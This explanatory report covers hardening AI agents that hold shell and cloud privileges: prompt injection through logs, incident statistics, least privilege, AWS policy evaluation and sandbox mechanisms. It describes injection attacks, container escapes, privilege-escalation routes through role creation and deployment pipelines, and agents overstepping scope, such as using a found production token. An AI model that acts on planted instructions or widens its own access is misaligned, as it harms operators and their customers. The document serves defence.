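# Hardening requirements for AI agents with shell and cloud privileges

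## What an infrastructure agent is and why it needs external limits

An infrastructure agent is an AI agent that can run shell commands and change cloud resources with its own or delegated permissions. Operations teams have begun to use these agents to investigate outages, read logs, restart services and edit the files that describe their servers. Hardening an agent means restricting the machine, accounts and network around it so that a wrong or hostile command does little damage. A hardening requirement is a restriction that an assessor can check, for example that the agent's shell holds no credential for production systems.

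### The agent loop

The agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can't act on its own, so a second program, the runtime, turns its output into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is a program that the runtime can start with chosen arguments.

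1. A message, an alert or a scheduled job supplies the goal. The runtime combines it with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any stored memory.
2. The runtime sends this text to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and its arguments.
3. The runtime carries out the call.
4. The runtime appends the result to the text and sends the whole of it to the model again. The loop ends when the model's output signals completion or the agent reaches a maximum number of steps.

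The fourth step matters most for security. Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that whatever a tool returns can influence the next choice of tool, so a line from a log file enters the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. No one can review the agent's commands in advance, as they would an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its tools and arguments only at run time.

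A shell is the command-line interface to an operating system. An agent with a shell can start any installed program, run scripts the model has just written, and reach every file and network address open to its user account. Cloud permissions extend that reach from one machine to everything in a cloud account. A single request to the provider's application programming interface (API) can create a server or delete a database. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which proposes a checkpoint for such requests, observes that once an agent holds the credentials, its reasoning determines which changes reach a resource. Write permission carries most of the risk. In the incidents that *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyses, tasks that change a system's state account for the vast majority of coding agents' severe failures, while read-only tasks are comparatively safe.

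### The systems around the agent

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Ordinary programs must make a system call to use these, and the kernel grants or refuses the call according to the permissions in force.

A container is a group of processes whose view of files, other processes and the network is restricted by the kernel. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel can be enough for a program to escape its container. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program that compromises this kernel must still get past the software that separates the virtual machine from its host.

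In a cloud account, a role is a named set of permissions, such as permission to read logs or restart a server. A person or program that takes on the role can do what it allows. An access token is a string of characters that a program attaches to its requests to show who it is or what it may do. With most tokens, anyone who has the token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. People and programs change a cluster by sending requests to its API server. A namespace is a named division of the cluster, and administrators can grant permissions in one namespace without granting them in others. Containers from different namespaces may still run on the same machine and share its kernel.

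### The example agent

The example agent is an infrastructure agent that investigates a failing web service in a single cloud account. The service runs in a Kubernetes cluster with a production namespace, which serves customers, and a staging namespace, where engineers try out changes. After an alert signals a rise in errors, the agent reads logs and metrics and runs diagnostic scripts in a shell. It is allowed to restart one deployment in staging. A deployment is the Kubernetes object that records which containers to run and how many copies. The agent proposes every other change as a pull request, an edit to the configuration files that takes effect only after a person reviews and merges it.

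That is the job the operator intends, but what the agent can do depends on the credentials and settings in its environment. If the shell runs on a machine that stores an administrator's token, an agent meant only to restart one staging deployment can delete the production database.

### Three causes of harm

A model can make mistakes without an adversary. The example agent might mistake the production database for the staging one because a configuration file is ambiguous. It might also restart a deployment repeatedly when the fault is in a database the deployment depends on, a runaway loop that Narasimha describes.

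In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from its operator. Logs are an obvious channel for attacking the example agent, since web services routinely record text that strangers send them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes this weakness to how language models work. Database software can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. He concludes that injection may never be fully preventable.

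A model can also exceed its authorised scope while pursuing its task. Suppose the example agent cannot reproduce the fault in staging, finds a production token in an old script and uses it to try a repair on the live service. The operator never authorised this repair, though it may be correct and nobody deceived the agent. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no attacker directing them.

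The most common causes differ between real incidents and research demonstrations. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, classified 199 reported agent incidents, of which 72 caused harm in real use. Of those, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. The most common cause was acting on the wrong target (23 cases), followed by high-impact actions that no confirmation or limit held back (21) and agents leaving their scope (10). Among 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, 76 were prompt injection. These counts come from public reports and may understate prompt injection, because victims can miss a successful attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, recorded 8,648 successful attacks in a public competition that asked attackers to leave no sign of the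 manipulation in the agent's final answer.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

An agent may request the deletion of a database because the model misread a name, followed an instruction planted in a log, or arrived at deletion as the quickest route to its goal. Within the model, these causes call for different remedies. Clearer information about the surroundings helps against error, while defences against prompt injection look for planted instructions and so don't help when there is no attacker. In the environment, however, the request carries the same token and has the same effect in all three cases.

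Designers can therefore assume that the agent may issue any command its environment permits. Narasimha's threat model gives the attacker full control over the agent's choice of tools and arguments, and it also covers harm without an adversary. According to David C, injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. These are worst-case assumptions rather than forecasts of how agents usually behave. They are chosen because a limit that stops an adversary's command also stops the same command when the model issues it by mistake.

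The argument for external limits assumes that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline simulations and ran five current models from four vendors through them. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. On the simulations that each model failed most often, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions, and still in 67% to 80% when the user's message repeated the relevant rule. A warning that named both the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to 1 session in 40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate stayed as high as 62% with other models. Because the simulations were built from known failures, they are weak evidence of how often an agent errs in daily work. The argument requires only that the rate is above zero and that instructions do not reliably bring it to zero.

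Another reason for external limits is that the environment bounds the harm an agent can do. A command that the kernel or the cloud API refuses has no effect, whatever led the model to issue it. The same experiment offers some support for this. Nearly all the simulations had a matched control with the same task but no hazard, and in those controls the same models caused harm in at most 1% of runs. Differences between the simulated situations explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. However, the experiment covered only five models of similar age, so it can hardly show what a much better one would do.

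The agent's "environment" must include more than its own machine. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of the security vendor Pillar Security, argues in an SC Media commentary that the boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. If a scheduled job uses administrator rights to run any script the example agent leaves in a shared folder, the agent effectively has administrator rights.

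If the model's behaviour cannot be guaranteed and the environment determines how much harm it can do, a dependable limit has to be part of the environment. A prompt instruction to leave production alone is not such a limit, because it works only if the model follows it. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted computer user. The kernel should enforce its protections even if that user falls for a phishing email. In the agents they examined, the model reads security guidance from text files, and later text can override that guidance.

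External limits cap the harm an agent can do, but they don't prevent all of it. The example agent can still restart the staging deployment at a bad time, and the restart will pass every permission check.

### Whether better models remove the need

Recent progress gives some support to the view that training will fix the problem at its source. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of its 138 sessions with untrusted instructions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on a subset of 63 simulations, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. A competition run by Dziemian and colleagues drew about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model and 8.5% against the least resistant.

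Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1% of the injections people wrote for a public contest now succeed against some recent models, but that more capable automated attackers still succeed reliably. Even a low success rate per attempt is weak protection against an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.5% and *n* at 200, the chance is about 63%. Real attackers usually know less about an agent's task than the contest's competitors did, so their *p* should be lower, but a busy web service may log thousands of requests from strangers in a day.

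Resistance to injection also does not prevent ordinary mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which withstood every planted instruction, still caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker. It looks like training could reduce some of these mistakes. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, a tool output had shown the hazard, but the agent's text never mentioned it before the agent acted. Other mistakes seem to come from missing information. In 53 of 208 harmful sessions, adding a warning about the hazard at least halved the harm when the same model chose again. A more careful model might look for this information before acting, but training cannot supply it. Better models are worth having because external limits have to stop them less often, but an operator still cannot predict from a model's quality what will happen in the remaining cases.

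### Why filtering commands is weaker than enforcement by the operating system

Many agents already come with a filter outside the model that checks each command against a list of forbidden commands (a denylist) or permitted ones before the shell runs it. Because the filter examines a command's text rather than its effect, it can miss harmful commands. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 denylists from public software projects. They found that, depending on the file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block that operation missed at least one command that performs it.

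Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested a group of checks on tool calls that included allowlists, denylists, scoped credentials and spending caps. Across the five models, 26 of 730 sessions ended in harm. When they adapted the scenarios to the checks, 98 of 352 did. The increase came mostly from cases where a check matched the form of an action and the adapted scenario changed only that form. The group of checks is too mixed to measure the effect of text filters alone.

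A filter also checks a command only before it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the application then cannot see or control any further programs the command launches. Operating system controls cover every process in the sandbox, an execution environment whose limits are enforced from outside the agent's process. A program must make a system call to open a file, and the kernel checks permissions at that point, regardless of which program makes the call or how the original command was worded. If the example agent's account lacks permission to read a folder, its operator does not need to foresee every command that might read it. NVIDIA expects such restrictions to make command lists redundant, but sees some use for the lists as a second layer in case someone has misconfigured the sandbox.

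However, the kernel controls only what happens on its own machine. It can allow or block a connection to the cloud provider, but because the connection is encrypted, it cannot distinguish a request to list databases from a request to delete them. The cloud role and the API that receives the request must therefore limit what the agent can do in the cloud.

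## Least privilege for agents that manage infrastructure

Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. It limits the damage from a mistake, a malicious program or an intruder on someone else's account. The best-known wording is from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that programs and users should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Security Design Principles* (2012) describes a 1974 article in which Saltzer had already included least privilege among five principles drawn from his work on Multics, an early multi-user system.

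Most programs have a job that is easy to identify. A backup program, for example, needs the same permissions every night to copy files. But the example agent's job changes with every alert, so permissions that suited yesterday's investigation may be too broad today. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on AI safety research by more than 100 contributors from industry, academia, government and civil society, adapts least privilege to this situation. It calls for permissions that fit an agent's current task and change with it, and for explicit authorisation of any increase.

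### Sandboxing and least agency

Least privilege concerns which permissions an agent receives. A sandbox confines the agent's processes on a machine, but an agent in a perfect sandbox may still hold an administrator's token for the whole cloud account. Conversely, an agent with a narrow cloud role may run under an engineer's own account on her laptop, where it can read all her files.

Pirch and colleagues distinguish both ideas from privilege separation, in which the component enforcing a rule has different permissions from the component handling untrusted input. All four agents they examined lacked this separation for file access. An attacker who gains control of the input-handling code in such an agent may also be able to bypass the file check.

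Least agency means giving an agent fewer tools and less freedom to act without a person. Narasimha uses the term more broadly, for the smallest set of tools, operations, resources and namespaces that a class of task requires, which includes permissions. Distinguishing agency from permissions helps because limits on either can fail separately. If an operator removes the example agent's tool for deleting databases but the token in its shell still permits deletion, the agent can still delete them with a single shell command. An agent with the right permissions might still restart its staging deployment two hundred times in one night unless the number of actions is capped or a person has to approve them.

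### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Agents often have excess permissions that nobody decided to grant. Some of these are ambient authority, meaning permissions a program can use merely because they are present in its environment. If an engineer starts the example agent from a terminal where she is already logged in to the cloud account, every command the agent runs can use her login.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) distinguishes excess authority from overly powerful tools. It models an agent as a language model *M*, tools *T*, an execution environment *E* and available authority *P*. Risk arises when *P* exceeds what the task requires and the tools pass the excess on. Shortening the list of tools changes *T* but may leave *P* unchanged.

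A program with its own authority can also misuse it on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so administrators had given it permission to write to files there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

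Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and its own directory permission, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until administrators added the directory permission. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to write to other directories and the set of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more.

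Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

The example agent becomes a confused deputy when a contractor who is allowed to see only staging asks it to summarise recent errors in production. The agent can read the production logs, so the contractor receives information he could not have accessed from his own account. Narasimha proposes allowing such a request only if both the agent and the person asking have permission, which requires tokens that identify both. This does not help when an alert starts the agent, because there is no person whose permissions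 could limit it. It also helps little when an administrator is asking, because her permissions exclude very little, so an instruction planted in a log can still make the agent do almost anything its own permissions allow.

Capabilities also depend on the program using the right one for each operation. A compiler does this because a programmer wrote each write operation for a known purpose. A language model that has mistaken production for staging will use the production capability. Besides separating an agent's authorities, the operator therefore has to remove those the task doesn't need.

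### Deriving the example agent's permissions

An operator can work out what the task needs by narrowing it in steps.

1. Describe the task without mentioning permissions. The example agent looks for the cause of errors in one web service. It may restart one deployment in staging, and it proposes every other change as a pull request.
2. List the operations this involves. The agent has to read logs and metrics, read the settings and status of Kubernetes objects, restart a deployment and open a pull request. It never has to create a server or change a role.
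3. Name the resources for each operation. The agent reads data about the failing service and no other. It restarts one deployment, which the permission identifies by name and namespace.
4. Add conditions. The agent may restart the deployment only while the alert is open, and the account that opens a pull request cannot approve or merge it.
5. Set an end. Read access lasts as long as the investigation. The permission to restart can expire after a few minutes.

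| Operation | Resource | Condition | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and metrics | The failing service, in production and staging | No access to other services' logs | The investigation |
| Read settings and status | The Kubernetes objects that make up the service | No stored passwords or keys | The investigation |
| Restart | One named deployment in staging | Alert still open; no other edit to the deployment | 15 minutes |
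| Open a pull request | The repository that holds the service's configuration | No approval or merging; no edits to the deployment pipeline | The investigation |

Kubernetes can express much of this through role-based access control (RBAC), rules that set who may perform which operations on which kinds of object. Narasimha's architecture gives agents roles that apply in a single namespace and are read-only by default. Agents have no access to stored secrets or to the RBAC rules themselves, and they may not run commands inside existing containers or issue tokens for other accounts. He argues that any of these abilities would lead directly to wider permissions.

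The restart takes more work because Kubernetes has no separate permission for restarting a deployment. The standard restart command changes a timestamp in the deployment's record, so the agent needs permission to edit that record. The record also specifies which program the containers run and which account they run under, and RBAC cannot allow one edit while forbidding the others. An operator who stopped at step 3 would have limited the permission to a single staging deployment but still let the agent run any program in staging. To prevent this, the operator can add an admission policy that rejects every edit except the timestamp, or build a small service that performs this one restart and give the agent access to that service alone.

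### How cloud policies combine

When the example agent sends a request to the cloud API, several policies usually apply at once, and different teams may have written them. In the terminology of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, four kinds matter most here:

- An identity policy belongs to a user or role and grants it permissions.
- A permissions boundary sets the maximum that identity policies can grant to that user or role.
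- A session policy restricts one temporary session, for example a single investigation.
- An organisation policy restricts every user and role in an account.

If *I*, *B*, *S* and *O* are the sets of actions that these policies allow, and *D* is the set of actions that any policy explicitly denies, then in simplified form

effective permissions = (*I* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*) − *D*

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so all four policies must allow an action, and an explicit denial in any of them blocks it. Suppose the example agent's identity policy allows it to read logs, read metrics, restart servers and create roles. The boundary allows everything except managing roles, the session policy allows only reading, and the organisation policy allows everything except access to payroll logs, which it explicitly denies. The agent can then read metrics and all logs except payroll logs.

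AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* confirms that these policies intersect and that a boundary grants nothing by itself. In one of its examples, a user's boundary allows storage, monitoring and computing services, while her identity policy only allows her to create new users. The two policies don't overlap, so she can do nothing. If a boundary or session policy is missing, AWS applies no limit at that point. An operator who forgets to attach the boundary will see no error, and the agent will keep working with more permissions than intended.

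The formula leaves out resource-based policies, which belong to a resource such as a storage folder and state who may use it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within one account these policies add to what identity policies grant. AWS (2025) gives the details in draft documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud. If a storage folder's policy grants access to a role, the boundary and session policy still limit that access. If it grants access directly to a role's temporary session, then neither they nor the identity policy limit it, unless one of them contains an explicit denial. Agents that use roles act through just such sessions. Let *R* be the permissions that resources grant to the role, *Q* those they grant directly to the session, and ∪ the union of two sets. A closer approximation for a role within one account is then

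effective permissions = (*O* ∩ (((*I* ∪ *R*) ∩ *B* ∩ *S*) ∪ *Q*)) − *D*

An identity policy alone does not let a user or program take on a role or use an encryption key. The policy stating who may take on the role, or the policy on the key, must also name that user or program explicitly. The account's root user, its original owner login, has full access by default without a policy. Requests from one account to another follow separate rules.

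A policy that explicitly denies an action protects more reliably than one that merely doesn't allow it. AWS's page on boundaries describes a user whose boundary explicitly denies access to a log folder and doesn't mention the service that stores secrets. He still can't open the log folder if someone adds a policy to it that grants him access, but he can read a stored secret if someone adds such a policy to the secret. The example agent's operator should therefore explicitly deny anything that must never happen, such as deleting a production database. An assessor must examine the policies on sensitive resources as well as the agent's role, because the role doesn't show permissions that a resource grants.

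### Permissions that look narrow

Some permissions let an agent obtain others, most clearly the permission to create or alter roles. An agent that can't read a database but can create roles may create one that can read it, and then use that role. AWS gives a similar example in its documentation, in which an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users. Zhang can't open the company's storage folders, but he can create a user who can. AWS concludes that María is in effect trusting him with that access.

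María limits Zhang with permissions boundaries. He can create users only if he attaches a particular boundary to them. His own boundary also forbids him to edit the boundary policies or remove them from anyone, because otherwise he could lift the limit himself. According to AWS, its customers use boundaries mainly to limit the roles that developers create. An infrastructure agent that must create roles needs the same arrangement, but most agents, including the example agent, do not need to create roles.

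Permission to start a machine can be just as broad. A cloud machine can have a role attached, and programs running on the machine can use that role's permissions. An agent that can start a machine, attach an administrator's role to it and run commands there has the administrator's permissions, even if the agent's own role covers only machines. FireMon's *AWS Permission Boundaries for Dummies*, a security vendor's introduction, describes the same problem with human administrators, who could assign too many permissions to a machine or to themselves. In AWS, attaching a role requires a separate permission, which an operator can restrict to named roles or withhold.

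A deployment pipeline is a series of automated jobs that test a change and install it on live systems. Goel calls pipelines a form of privilege amplification because their jobs often hold production credentials that the agent's own sandbox lacks. An agent that can edit the pipeline can run its own commands with those credentials. The example agent can't edit the pipeline, but it may get the same access by opening a pull request. Many pipelines run tests on a pull request before anyone has reviewed it, and the agent may have written those tests. If the test job can reach production, the agent can reach it through the tests. The operator therefore has to run jobs on unreviewed changes without production credentials, and require a person's approval for any edit to the pipeline.

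A review of least privilege has to follow these connections. It starts with the permissions in the agent's own role, adds those of every identity the agent could create, alter or run code as, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The result is a list of what the agent can actually do. In a large account, this list can be long and hard to complete because it depends on which jobs and machines run code that the agent can change.

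### An experiment with excess permissions

Goel's paper, published in May 2026, includes a small experiment on giving an agent more authority than its task needs. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had tools to read and write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start a pipeline. Goel built four artificial scenarios and ran each ten times without protection and ten times with a protection suited to it, for 80 runs in total. A run counted as unsafe if the agent did something beyond the task's intended scope, such as reading a secret.

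| Scenario | Protection | Unsafe runs, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell available where file tools suffice | List of permitted tools | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% |
| Instructions planted in a repository | Filter on the content | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
| Secrets in the shell's environment | Removal of the secrets | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Pipeline script that leaks secrets | Policy check on the pipeline | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

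Filtering the content was the weakest protection. Goel attributes this to planted instructions being hard to tell from text that belongs to the task. Filtering was also the slowest protection. It added about 3,219 seconds to the running time because the agent kept retrying around the filtered text, while removing the secrets added 23 seconds.

Ten runs is a small sample, and all ten would still be safe about 5% of the time if the true rate of unsafe behaviour were 26%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the removal of secrets, since an agent cannot read a secret that is absent. It matters more for the policy check, whose result depends on recognising a harmful script. Goel also did not adapt the scripts to the check afterwards. When Wang and colleagues did this against their own set of checks, the harm increased greatly.

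The baseline rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. Goel wrote the scenarios to make the risks visible, tested a single model, and offers the results as an illustration rather than an estimate of how common the problem is. The results do show that excess permission can cause harm even when the software has no flaw. In the scenario with secrets in the environment, the tools and the operating system worked as designed.

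### Who has to limit the permissions

The company that develops an agent usually doesn't know which databases its customers have, and the customer may not be able to change how the agent requests permissions. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues therefore divide the work. They ask agent developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity, specify which actions are out of scope, and build in checks before each tool call and limits on the rate of calls. Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to use, adapt this scope to their own systems, decide which actions need fresh authorisation and make sure the agent does not run with excessive rights on its host machine. Cloud platforms supply isolated execution environments with restricted access to files and networks. The developer is responsible for enforcing that isolation if it controls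 the product; otherwise the deployer and the cloud platform share that responsibility.

For the example agent, the developer would provide a way to request the staging restart as a separate permission, and the operator would decide which deployment it covers and who approves it. Under this division, cloud platforms are responsible only for isolated environments. In practice, they also evaluate every request against the access policies, and a customer can't correct an error in that evaluation.

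Bengio and colleagues call least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement on managing the risks of agents. They cite guidance from Singapore, the United States and China, including a recommendation from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology not to give agents administrator rights. They also say least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation, and they describe their findings on agents as exploratory.

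### When nobody can list the permissions in advance

One objection is that this method works only for tasks whose steps are known in advance. At the start of an investigation, nobody knows whether the fault lies in the database, an expired certificate or a network rule. A list that covered every possible repair would be almost as broad as administrator access, while a shorter one might leave the agent unable to finish. Goel concedes in the threat model that it is difficult to constrain an agent's authority without breaking something it needs to do. In the experiment, the list of permitted tools reduced the number of completed tasks by a tenth.

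The objection is much stronger for changes than for reading. An investigation may lead anywhere, but most of it is reading, and state-changing tasks caused the vast majority of the severe failures that *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* analyses. An operator can therefore give the agent fairly broad read access by default and grant permission to change things only when needed. With this approach, called time-limited elevation, the agent asks for one operation on one resource, a person or an automatic rule approves or refuses, and the permission expires after a set time. The operator no longer has to predict every repair, and only has to decide in advance which kinds of request are possible and who may approve them. Unix administrators have long worked in a similar way with sudo, a command that runs a single program with another user's rights, usually the administrator's.

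Cloud providers already offer much of the necessary tooling. AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes temporary access based on policy templates, in which the requester fills in details such as a resource's name and AWS applies the completed policy to one session. For the example agent, a template might allow a restart and leave only the deployment's name to fill in. Like a session policy, the template can only limit permissions that the underlying user or role already has. A separate service has to open the sessions, because an agent that could open them under that role itself could leave out the restriction.

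Temporary elevation can also have permanent effects, because a role created during a 15-minute window still exists after the window closes. AWS handles this by placing permissions boundaries on any role that someone creates or manages through temporary access. An operator can instead bar elevated sessions from creating roles or credentials.

Read-only access is safer than write access but not harmless. Logs may contain customer data, and Goel gives the example of a failed pipeline job that writes access keys into its error log. An agent that can read such a key can use it to access everything the key permits, so default read access has to exclude places that store secrets, and someone has to keep secrets out of the logs. Broad read access also gives a hijacked agent more data to disclose if it can connect to external systems.

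A short permission window also protects less than its length suggests. An agent that holds a permission for 15 minutes a day holds it about 1% of the time, which helps against a mistake that could happen at any moment. But an attacker can plant an instruction in a log telling the agent to request elevation, and so does not have to wait for the window. The protection then depends on whoever approves the request. If approvers see only the agent's explanation, they may be reading text the attacker influenced, so the request should also show the exact operation and resource, taken from the policy itself.

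People are slow to approve requests and become careless when requests are frequent. In Goel's qualitative comparison of six measures, human approval rates high on security but has the lowest autonomy and the highest latency. Goel also warns of approval fatigue and notes that an approved operation can still contain errors. The paper recommends human approval for high-risk operations and automatic rules for the rest. A rule could then approve the example agent's staging restart within seconds if the alert is open and the agent has not already restarted the deployment several times, while a repair in production would wait for an engineer. During an outage at night, that wait may do more harm than the mistake it guards against. An operator can shorten the wait by approving production changes in advance, but accepts the risk that the agent will make a wrong change.

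## Isolating the agent's shell from the host

A narrow cloud role does not protect the machine that the agent's shell runs on. The example agent writes diagnostic scripts and runs them on a machine in the cluster, where a faulty or hostile script could read other programs' files, use up the memory or exploit a flaw in the kernel. A sandbox prevents much of this by enforcing limits from outside the agent's process. Four questions describe any sandbox:

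- What may enter? This covers the files, credentials, devices and incoming connections that programs inside can use.
- What may leave? Files, messages and network connections all count, including files that other software picks up later.
- What may programs inside consume? The answer sets limits on processor time, memory, disk space, the number of processes and how long they run.
- What must the operator trust? The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold.

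An operator who reports only that the agent runs in a virtual machine has said what isolates it, but not what may enter or leave the sandbox, what resources the agent's scripts may use, or for how long. In the example agent's sandbox, a copy of the failing service's configuration and an extract from its logs may enter, and the results of the agent's scripts and a proposed change may leave. The scripts may use one processor core and a fixed amount of memory until the investigation ends.

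The isolation mechanism largely determines what the operator has to trust. The four common mechanisms on Linux are process confinement, containers, user-space kernels and lightweight virtual machines.

### Process confinement and Sandlock

A confined process runs directly on the host's kernel, but with fewer rights than an ordinary program. Linux supports this with Landlock and seccomp. Landlock lets a program give up access to files and network ports, for itself and for every program it starts. Seccomp lets a program set a filter, and the kernel refuses any system call the filter forbids. Neither feature requires administrator rights, so both are practical on a developer's laptop. The process still shares the host's entire kernel, along with any files the rules leave open. The trusted computing base therefore includes millions of lines of kernel code, and a flaw in any part the process can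 reach may undo the confinement.

Fixed rules also cannot settle every case in advance. An operator can decide before a script starts that it may write to one scratch folder, but whether a connection is acceptable may depend on an address the script chooses as it runs. Seccomp alone cannot check that address, because the address is stored in the script's own memory. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) divides the checks between the kernel and a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.

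1. Before the script starts, Sandlock translates every rule with a known answer into Landlock and seccomp rules. These cover readable and writable folders, network ports and forbidden system calls. The kernel then enforces them without any help.
2. When a decision depends on a value that exists only at run time, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the requested address, checks the copy against the permitted destinations, and makes the connection itself using that copy. The script can't substitute another address after the check, because the kernel never goes back to the script's version.
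4. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation. It also refuses to start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock features it needs.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run, for example by cutting off the network once installation has finished and the tests begin. It can detect this from the name and arguments of the program that is starting. Wang and Zheng treat the name and arguments only as a signal, since a hostile program can rename or rewrite a tool. For containment, they rely on the kernel rules and the network list.

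On one workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command. Docker, a widely used container engine, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command, or roughly a quarter of a second. Redis, a database that handles many small requests, completed about 75,200 writes per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. In Docker it reached about 76% of its unconfined speed. The Redis test relied mostly on fixed rules. In a separate test of network messages, the supervisor's overhead raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. This delay would matter little to an agent that waits a second for each model response, but it might matter to a program that exchanges thousands of small messages.

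The developers took these measurements themselves. They also ran ten simple checks, such as reading a forbidden file or exceeding a memory limit, and Sandlock behaved as configured in all ten. The checks confirm that the rules work, but they are weak evidence that Sandlock would resist an attacker. An operator has to trust Sandlock's roughly 7,000 lines of code, the agent runtime that embeds it, and the kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend a virtual machine instead for running hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

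### Containers

Containers share the host's kernel. Their trusted computing base consists of that kernel and the container engine, which creates and configures containers and usually runs with administrator rights.

A container's configuration determines how much of the kernel it can reach. Docker blocks about 44 system calls by default, and an operator can block more, according to *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products for AI-generated code and found that the only container product, tested in its default setup, had no system-call filter. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether agents could escape containers. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that every success depended on a known misconfiguration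 or an already disclosed flaw.

Containers usually add little overhead once they are running. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of earlier measurements, describes processor performance as often close to that of the bare machine, and containers need no memory for a second kernel. System calls can be an exception. With the host kernel's protections against data leaks through the processor switched on, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ParaCell*, timed one of the simplest system calls at 404 nanoseconds in an ordinary container and 96 nanoseconds in a container inside its own virtual machine. Those protections slow every system call from an ordinary container, while programs in a virtual machine mostly call their own kernel instead of the host's.

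### User-space kernels

gVisor, which Google developed, places a second kernel between the container and the host. It is called a user-space kernel because it runs as an ordinary program without the privileges of the host's kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes its two parts. The Sentry answers the container's system calls, and the Gofer passes file requests on to the host. When one of the example agent's scripts asks for the time or starts another program, the Sentry handles the call and contacts the host kernel only if it has to.

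The trusted computing base still includes the host kernel and gVisor's own code, but a script has much less direct access to the kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 system calls that the Sentry may make to the host. An attacker would normally have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the part of the host that those calls expose.

How much gVisor slows a program down depends heavily on the work. Anthropic reports almost no overhead for pure computation, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare setting, reports a smaller slowdown of 20% to 40% for reading files from start to finish, which needs fewer system calls. Each new network connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds. gVisor also doesn't support every Linux system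 call, so some programs fail in it, and operators need to test their diagnostic tools there before relying on them during an outage.

### Lightweight virtual machines

A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine with only a few simulated devices. Firecracker runs microVMs, and Kata Containers places containers inside them. A script in a microVM shares the host's processor and physical memory but not its kernel. The trusted computing base consists of the hypervisor that separates the virtual machine from the host, the program that simulates its devices, and the hardware and host software they rely on. Firecracker's default filter limits it to 55 of the host's system calls.

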